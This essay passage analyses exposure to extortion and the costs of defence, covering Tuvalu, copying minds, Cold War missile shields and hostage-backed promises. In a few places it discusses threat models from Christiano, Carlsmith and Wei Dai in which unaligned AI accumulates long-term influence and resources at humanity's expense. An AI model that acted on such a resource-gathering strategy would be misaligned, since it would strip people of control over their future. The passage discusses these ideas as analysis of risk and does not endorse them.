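The Tuvaluan government's priority is still the land. "We are not planning to abandon our homeland," the prime minister, Feleti Teo, said in November 2026, according to PINA's *Tuvalu rejects abandoning homeland, calls for climate protection and energy investment* (2026). PINA's *Tuvalu reclaims land as sea-level rise threatens future* (2026) reports that the country has built 15.3 hectares of new ground above flood level and is adding another ten. Together, these are about 1% of its 26 square kilometres. A treaty with Australia also offers 280 Tuvaluans a year permanent residence, whatever their reason for moving. Moving the present population at that rate would take 43 years and would leave the islands exposed.

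The archive gives Tuvalu something new to protect. Some families want only relatives or their own community to see what they record, so the project needs different levels of access. A thief who got past them could threaten to publish the material. Rothe and colleagues warn that storing the archive with foreign technology companies would make Tuvalu dependent on them. The project's staff want Tuvalu to host the data itself, but servers on the islands could flood. An encrypted copy abroad, with Tuvaluans holding the key, would reduce both the dependence and the risk of losing the archive in a flood.

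### Why saving others does not compensate the dead

An insurer can compensate the owner of a burnt house because the person who lost the house receives the money, but nobody can compensate someone who has been killed. If guards save nine villages out of ten, the people killed in the tenth get nothing in return. John Rawls made this a general objection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), criticising utilitarians for weighing one person's losses against other people's gains as if they all belonged to a single person.

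Guards who can save either nine villages or one should normally save the nine. The larger number is a reason to choose the nine, but it doesn't make the loss any smaller for the people who die in the other village or for their families.

Dispersal lowers the share of a country's people that one attack can kill, but it doesn't lessen the loss to the family of someone who is killed. In 2006 Palestinian militants captured an Israeli soldier, Gilad Shalit. Israel had more than seven million other citizens and one of the strongest armies in the region, yet in 2011 it agreed to release 1,027 prisoners to get him back.

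Schelling noted in a 1968 essay that people respond very differently to named and unnamed victims. They will send money to save a particular girl who needs an operation, but will hardly notice a report that poorer hospitals will cause a few more deaths. An extortionist with few weapons may therefore gain more by naming a victim than by threatening to kill somebody at random.

### Storing people and copying minds

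Christiano raised the possibility of storing humans and reviving them later. An engineered plague couldn't infect them in storage, and an AI could go on gathering influence on their behalf. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* points out that some values require surviving humans who can decide later what to spend resources on, and storage would meet that requirement. But it wouldn't help people who want to live with their families now, and if everyone were in storage, nobody would be awake to check that the AI was still doing what they wanted. The storage site would also be an attractive target, since the people inside couldn't flee and an attacker might only have to cut off the cooling.

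As of 2026, nobody can store a living person and revive them. Companies keep several hundred bodies at about −196°C, but they accept people only after legal death, and no one knows how to bring them back. In 2023, University of Minnesota researchers reported that rat kidneys stored at very low temperatures for up to 100 days worked after being warmed and transplanted. A whole body is much harder, because every organ has to cool and warm without cracking or filling with ice, and the brain has to keep its memories. Clinics routinely freeze human embryos, and a boy born in 2025 grew from one frozen in 1994. Embryos could serve as a protected reserve for humanity, but they can't restore anyone who has died.

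Copying a mind is further off. It would mean recording whatever in the brain holds a person's memories and character, then running it on a computer or building it into a new body. In 2024 scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion. In 2025 another group published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, less than a millionth of the volume of a human brain. Both groups had to slice up dead tissue. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what determines how strongly one neuron affects another, and nobody knows whether a copy of a human mind running on a computer would be conscious.

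If people could be copied, a backup might seem to protect a person as it protects a novel. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a machine that records the exact state of every cell in a traveller's body, destroys the body, and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds a replica out of new matter. The replica remembers stepping into the booth and carries on with the traveller's plans. Parfit argued that this is about as good as ordinary survival, because what matters is the continuity of memories, intentions and character, whatever causes it.

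The obvious objection is that the traveller died in the booth. Parfit strengthened it by imagining a newer machine that leaves the original alive but fatally damages their heart. The traveller has a few days to live and can talk to the replica on Mars. Most people would feel that they were about to die and find little comfort in the replica.

Bernard Williams had argued earlier that copying cannot preserve identity. A machine that makes one replica could make two. They would be two different people, so they could not both be the original, and neither would have the better claim. Parfit agreed about identity but concluded that it isn't what matters. Each replica would be related to the traveller exactly as a single one would be, so it would be odd if making a second replica turned a success into a failure.

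The dispute affects how much a backup would lower exposure. Someone certain that Parfit is right would expect to lose only the time since the last copy, while someone certain that he is wrong would expect to lose everything. A person who thinks the chances are even might treat the copy as restoring about half. But the hostage's family, who often pay the ransom, may see it differently. Parfit imagined loving a woman called Mary Smith, who then uses such a machine, and argued that he ought to love her replica. Cohen's idea of personal value suggests a reason to resist this, because the replica remembers meeting him but never did.

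### Copied minds as hostages

A copy that can suffer could be used as a hostage, whether or not Parfit is right about identity. If he is right, the person who was copied has as much reason to dread the copy's pain as their own. Otherwise the copy is somebody else, but most people would still give something up to stop an extortionist from torturing another person, especially one who shares their memories. Copies might therefore weaken threats of death but make it easier to threaten torture.

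Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of destroying the copy at each site and a 5% chance of stealing it, with all these chances independent.

| Copies | Chance of losing every copy | Chance that at least one is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
| 10 | about one in ten trillion | 40.1% |

If the owner rates losing every copy and having one stolen as equally bad, at 1,000 each, the expected loss is 100 with one copy. It is also 100 with two, because the added risk of theft cancels out the lower risk of losing every copy. With three, it rises to about 143. An owner who fears theft more than losing every copy would do better with one copy than with two. Keeping no copies makes the loss certain, so it would be the best choice only for an owner who thought theft more than 19 times as bad as losing every copy.

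A thief who steals one copy of a digital mind can make more. In the exposure formula, an attack can take at most everything the victim already values. The thief can exceed that limit by creating new victims, and could threaten to run a thousand of them for the price of the computing. As with stolen data, paying the thief would buy only a promise to delete the file.

Encryption would help protect stored copies of a mind. The owner could lock each copy and split the key into five parts, as with Shamir's passwords, so that stealing a file would not be enough to run it. But a computer has to unlock a mind to run it, so people who wanted to live as copies would be exposed while they were running.

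Thieves who get hold of an AI system's files can already copy it. Nobody knows whether any existing system can suffer, but a principal who believed their system could suffer would have a reason to pay for its safety, even if the belief were mistaken.

### Exposed in principle, or for lack of money

Some goods are exposed only because nobody has paid to protect them. A useful test is whether an attack would still take anything away if the owner had unlimited money and plenty of warning. With enough spares, Ukraine would lose very little when a missile destroyed a transformer. Genebanks could collect the wild relatives of crops that are missing from their collections. An archivist could photograph every letter in Kharkiv, which would save the words but not the paper the writer touched.

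Guards and distance can make an attack on a painting, a holy site or a living person less likely to succeed, but no amount of money could fully restore what a successful attack destroyed. Restoring a reef is enough for someone who wants there to be coral, but not for someone who shares Elliot's view that restored nature is worth less than the original. A secret is exposed in principle once more than one person has to know it.

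Goods that fail the test need much better guards. For example, suppose a single attack could destroy a good worth 1,000, and making the threat costs an extortionist 15. If the owner could restore 99% of the value, the threat would be worth at most 10, so it would be unprofitable even without guards. If the owner could restore only 40%, as with the town's medieval church, guards would have to stop more than 97.5% of attacks to make the threat unprofitable. For a living person, whom nobody can restore, they would have to stop more than 98.5%. A government might be able to protect a president that well, but not its whole population.

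## What protection costs and what it can provoke

A government has to pay a president's guards every year, whether or not anyone threatens the president. A rival with nobody to guard can invest what it would have spent on guards.

Suppose two rivals start with 100 each and could both grow at 30% a year, but one spends enough on defence to slow its growth to 27%. After 20 years the defender has about 11,900, which is about 63% of its rival's 19,000. The gap looks smaller when measured in time, because the defender reaches 19,000 only about two years after its rival.

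Delay may not matter much in the very long run. Christiano argues in *The strategy-stealing assumption* that human decisions might speed up or slow down the settlement of space by decades, while astronomical events take millions of millennia. That is reassuring if there is enough for everyone, but if the two rivals want the same galaxies, or the richer one could overrun the poorer, their relative wealth matters more than the delay.

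Christiano also considers a rival that cares more about the future than humans do. If unaligned AI had 1% of the world's resources and spent all of them on long-term influence, while humans spent only a tenth of theirs, he would not be surprised if it ended up with 10% of the influence. He treats this as a one-time advantage, which a majority might reverse by taxing savers. He expects, though not confidently, that such differences will mostly be small, because what people want in the short term is largely compatible with defending themselves and gathering resources. Wei Dai replied that even a one-time disadvantage could make people lose much of the universe's potential value.

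The disadvantage can be one-time or can keep growing, depending on the defence. If the defender finished building after five years and went back to growing at 30%, it would stay at 89% of its rival's size. If it kept growing at 27%, it would fall below 10% within a century, assuming such fast growth could last that long. A shelter dug under a new building is close to the first case. Guards and quarantines are closer to the second, because they cost money for as long as the danger lasts.

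Conceding can be cheaper than defence. A single demand would have to take 37% of the victim's wealth to do as much damage as 20 years of the slower growth that defence causes. The threshold is lower if the victim cares about its wealth relative to the rival's, because the rival gains whatever the victim hands over. If each starts with 100, a payment of 23 leaves the victim with 77 and the rival with 123. The victim then has about 63% of the rival's wealth, the same ratio that the slower growth would produce. But repeated demands can cost more than defence. A victim that gave up 10% of its wealth every four years would have only 59% of what it could have had after five payments, not counting what the rival did with the money.

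The rival may also have to spend on defence, since others could attack its factories and power supplies, and it has to pay for the weapons behind its threats. If these costs slow its growth to 28.5%, the defender ends up with 79% as much as the rival instead of 63%. *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (Schelling, 1967) discusses a remark by the economist Frederic Scherer, who could not see the logic of weighing one's own costs against an enemy's. Whether the comparison makes sense depends on what the defender wants. A country that only wants its people to live well has little reason to care what its rival spends, but one that could be conquered if it fell too far behind has to consider its rival's costs as well as its own.

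Ordinary rivals can save money by agreeing to keep smaller arsenals. Carlsmith points out that this would not work with locust-like agents if they enjoyed building weapons for its own sake. The defender would then have to match their arsenal or find protection that costs less than the weapons it stops.

### Threats made before the defence is ready

Most defences take time to build, and an extortionist who learns of one has a reason to act before it works. Suppose an extortionist expects to get away with only one demand. The town would pay 400 today, but its stores are growing by 30% a year, so in five years the extortionist could ask for almost 1,500. Then the town announces a project that will cut its exposure to 10 within five years. Waiting no longer makes sense, so the extortionist demands 400 at once. The town still does better than if it had never started the project, but it would have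 paid nothing if it had finished before the extortionist found out.

The extortionist might instead demand that the town stop building. Agreeing would do the town little harm at first but leave it open to every later demand, so it should consider all of those demands before it agrees.

Rothenberg (1967), in *Strategy, Arms Control, and the Deployment of Defensive Weapons Systems*, analyses the same problem between nuclear powers. If a defence takes a long time to build and one side can hide the work, whoever starts first may gain a large advantage, which gives the other side a reason to add weapons quickly or even to strike before the defence is complete. If both sides could build in secret, neither could risk starting second. Slow, visible work is safer because each side can wait to see whether the other has begun. Rothenberg thought city shelters and missile interceptors were safer in this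 way because nobody could hide them.

Secrecy protects a defence while it is being built, but it makes rivals more suspicious of one another. Once the defence works, hiding it does little to discourage an attack, and Rothenberg warns that it could mislead an enemy into starting a war it would otherwise have avoided. For a town worried about extortion, the best time to reveal a defence is usually as soon as it works.

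Speed helps too, and a defender can often reduce exposure sooner by choosing the right order of measures. Take the town whose exposure falls from 800 to 10 once it has walls, ten sites and a way to restore 75% of any loss. Suppose the arrangements for restoring losses take a month, the sites a year and the walls five years, and the town can work on only one at a time. If it starts with the walls, its exposure stays at 800 for five years and at 400 for another year. If it works from quickest to slowest, its exposure falls to 200 after a month and to 20 a year later. Exposure ends at 10 either way, but working from quickest to slowest leaves an extortionist much less to gain in the meantime.

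Emergency measures can also cover the gap, though not for long. Schelling (1980) observes in *Surprise Attack and Disarmament* that people who expect an attack can evacuate or go underground, and an air force can keep its bombers aloft, but nobody can do so indefinitely. An enemy may wait until the pilots are tired and the fuel has run out. Schelling suggests designing an alert that lasts longer, even if it offers less protection at its peak, and using the time to negotiate. A town could similarly move its most valuable medicines into ordinary houses while it builds proper stores.

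### When a shield looks like a threat

During the Cold War, many strategists argued that a country could make war more likely by protecting its own people. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling, 2005), first published in 1960, compares a standoff between two nuclear forces to an exchange of hostages. Each side's population is at the other's mercy, so neither dares to attack. Schelling concluded that weapons able to kill civilians but not to destroy the enemy's missiles could be the safer kind, because they gave neither side a reason to strike first.

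A shield might upset this balance. Suppose countries A and B have 100 missiles each, and either could destroy 80 of the other's by attacking first. A then builds a shield that can stop 20 missiles. If B fires all 100 of its missiles at A's cities, 80 still get through. But if A attacks first, B has only 20 missiles left, and the shield can stop them all. Because the shield protects A much better if A attacks first, B may conclude that A is preparing to attack, and decide to fire its missiles before it loses them.

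Shelters can have a similar effect. Rothenberg argues that they could reduce the expected damage from a weakened retaliation to a level the attacker would accept, although only elaborate blast shelters would do much without interceptors. From 1974 the American defense secretary, James Schlesinger, wanted the United States to be able to carry out limited nuclear strikes, partly to make its threats more believable. According to Scientific American's *Limited Nuclear War*, he and other officials came to see a large expansion of civil defence as a necessary part of this strategy.

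The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in May 1972 on the reasoning that if neither side could shield its cities, both would have reason to fear retaliation, and neither would need more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. The treaty prohibited either country from defending its whole territory against long-range missiles and allowed each only two defence sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. The treaty did not restrict shelters.

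There was already evidence that shields encouraged the other side to arm. The United States had begun putting several warheads on each missile, partly to get past Soviet interceptors. Britain later spent about £1 billion modifying its submarine missiles so that they could still reach Moscow. Rothenberg expected this kind of response because extra missiles and decoys were cheaper than the defences they had to beat. A cautious opponent would also add more than it needed, because it couldn't be sure how well the shield worked. The country that built the shield might then suffer more in a war than if it hadn't built one.

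The case against leaving people exposed is also strong. The most obvious objection is moral, since a government that could save millions of its citizens would be choosing not to. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, resisted the American argument for limiting defences. The treaty did not end the arms race either, and the number of Soviet warheads able to reach the United States multiplied over the next 15 years.

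Defences can also make a first strike less tempting. Rothenberg argues that a country whose missiles and people are both reasonably safe can risk waiting out a crisis. Protection may also make its threat to retaliate more believable. Suppose an enemy destroys some of its missiles and warns that it will bomb the cities if the country hits back. Retaliation would be suicidal without shelters, but with them the country might survive the bombing, so the enemy has more reason to expect retaliation and less reason to attack in the first place. This argument fails if the enemy bombs the cities in its first strike, because the shelters will already have provided most of the protection they can.

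How much a defense alarms an opponent therefore depends a good deal on what it protects. Interceptors around missile silos should be less alarming than interceptors around cities, because they make a country harder to disarm but do not protect its cities from retaliation.

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, saying it needed defences against missiles from countries such as North Korea. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger shield, later named Golden Dome, which was also meant to stop Russian and Chinese missiles. That May he said it would cost $175 billion and take about three years. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that month that orbiting interceptors meant to stop only one or two missiles could cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years.

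China and Russia condemned the plan as deeply destabilising. In 2018 Vladimir Putin had presented several new Russian weapons, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile, as an answer to American defences. Supporters of the shield reply that Russia and China would be improving their arsenals anyway, and that Russia still has interceptors around Moscow. Both sides may be partly right. It is hard to tell how many weapons a country builds because of a shield, especially when its leaders have an interest in blaming the shield for their buildup.

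The argument for mutual exposure applies only partly to the rivals that worry Carlsmith and Dai, because it needs hostages on both sides. If a rival has no population to lose, people who leave their own cities unprotected get no comparable restraint in return. Building shelters might still alarm the rival if people could attack its data centres and it was counting on their fear of retaliation to stop them. Air filters and seed vaults should alarm it less when their owners have no weapons that could do it serious harm.

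### Hostages that support promises

Exposure can also help people cooperate, because a party that stands to lose something by breaking its word is easier to believe. The economist Oliver Williamson, in *Credible Commitments* (1983), contrasts threats, which one side uses to gain an advantage, with commitments that make an exchange safer for both.

Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, works through an example with a manufacturer and a buyer. Suppose the manufacturer has to spend 10 on equipment that has no other use, and then 30 to fill the order. The buyer will learn later what the product is worth to it, with every value from 0 to 100 equally likely. If the buyer can cancel without paying, the manufacturer must charge 50 to break even, and the buyer takes delivery half the time.

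Now suppose the buyer agrees to forfeit 10 if it cancels. The manufacturer can break even at a price of 40. The buyer takes delivery whenever the product is worth more than 30, which happens 70% of the time. Its expected profit rises from 12.5 to 14.5, so it gains by giving the manufacturer a hostage.

In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, Raub (2009) says that a hostage given to back a promise works only if it is worth more to the person making the promise than what they would gain by breaking it. Raub takes an example from Schelling in which a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to free his prisoner, but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can save himself by confessing to something that the kidnapper could use for blackmail. If he has nothing to confess, he might have to commit a crime in front of the kidnapper.

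Protection can remove trust as well as danger. Suppose a town promises not to raid a neighbour's fields, although a raid would gain it 30. The neighbour can believe the promise if it could do 40 worth of damage in return. If the town builds defences that cut this to 10, the promise is no longer believable. But an extortionist who gives up 15 to make a threat will keep making demands until the town's exposure is below 15, so in this example no level of exposure both keeps the promise believable and stops the extortion.

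The town can avoid this problem by protecting its people and instead depositing 40 with someone both sides trust, who would give it to the other side only if the town raided the fields. The deposit limits what the town can lose, and nobody has to threaten a child to enforce the promise. Ancient rulers had fewer options, and Schelling describes how they exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass. He suggests that exchanging a son for a daughter may also have let affection grow in later generations.

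Whoever holds a deposit may be tempted to keep it. Williamson warns that a supplier could provoke the buyer into cancelling, or falsely claim to have bought equipment. The safest hostage is precious to its owner but worthless to the holder, which is why Williamson advises a king with two equally beloved daughters to send the ugly one. The same quality makes people's homes and families useful to an extortionist, even if he places no value on them himself.

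Making a party less vulnerable does the least harm to trust when it has other reasons to keep its promises. Raub notes that people often cooperate because they expect to meet again, or because others will hear if they cheat. A company that improves its backups doesn't become less reliable to its customers, because they can still sue it or shop elsewhere. The danger is greater between powerful strangers when no court can enforce their promises, particularly if one could gain so much from a single betrayal that it would never need the other again.

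A rival that wants only growth could put up a deposit too, since it values resources. If it refused, or could take the deposit back by force, others would have little reason to rely on its promises. People with cities and families to lose might then find it easier to form alliances against it.

### Who is left unprotected

The people who most need protection cannot always afford it. Suppose an extortionist can threaten either of two equally populous districts at a cost of 15. The rich district would pay up to 100 and the poor one up to 40, because it has less money. The extortionist chooses the rich district, which then spends 50 on defences that reduce the most it would pay to 10. Since that is less than the threat costs, the extortionist turns to the poor district, as pirates turned to ships without guards. Defences would cost the poor district 50 too, more than the 40 it would pay an extortionist,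 so it goes without them and receives a demand it would have escaped if the rich district had stayed undefended.

A government that measured exposure in money would also protect the rich district first. The poor district's lower figure reflects what its people can afford, not how much their lives matter. The remedy in this example is easy, because the rich district has saved up to 100 by spending 50. If it contributed 10 and the poor district paid 40, both could be safe.

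Even free protection can fail to reach some people. At the start of the Second World War, the British government gave poorer households steel shelters for their gardens, but many families in crowded inner-city streets had no garden. In September 1940, a week after heavy bombing of London began, a group from the East End occupied the Savoy Hotel's shelter in protest. When Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, the most seriously injured person was a seven-year-old girl in a Bedouin village that had no shelters.

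Governments also tend to protect what they need to govern or fight. Under the 1974 limit of one missile-defence site each, the Soviet Union kept its interceptors around Moscow. The United States put its interceptors near missile silos in North Dakota and shut the site down in 1976. Neither site did much to protect people in other cities.

The people left exposed may live in another country. Rothenberg described Western Europe as a Soviet hostage that offset America's advantage in long-range weapons. If the United States had shielded its own cities, the Soviet Union could still have threatened Paris or Hamburg. Shielding American cities might have helped Europeans by making it safer for the United States to defend them, but Rothenberg expected this benefit to last only until the Soviet Union responded.

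Schelling also saw a danger to allies if neither superpower could disarm the other. The superpowers would be safer from each other, but their nuclear forces might cancel out, leaving the United States less able to deter attacks on other countries. Smaller countries might then have to find their own protection.

Some defences also protect the neighbours instead of diverting attackers to them. For example, a rich district that fits air filters can make its poorer neighbours safer from an epidemic too.
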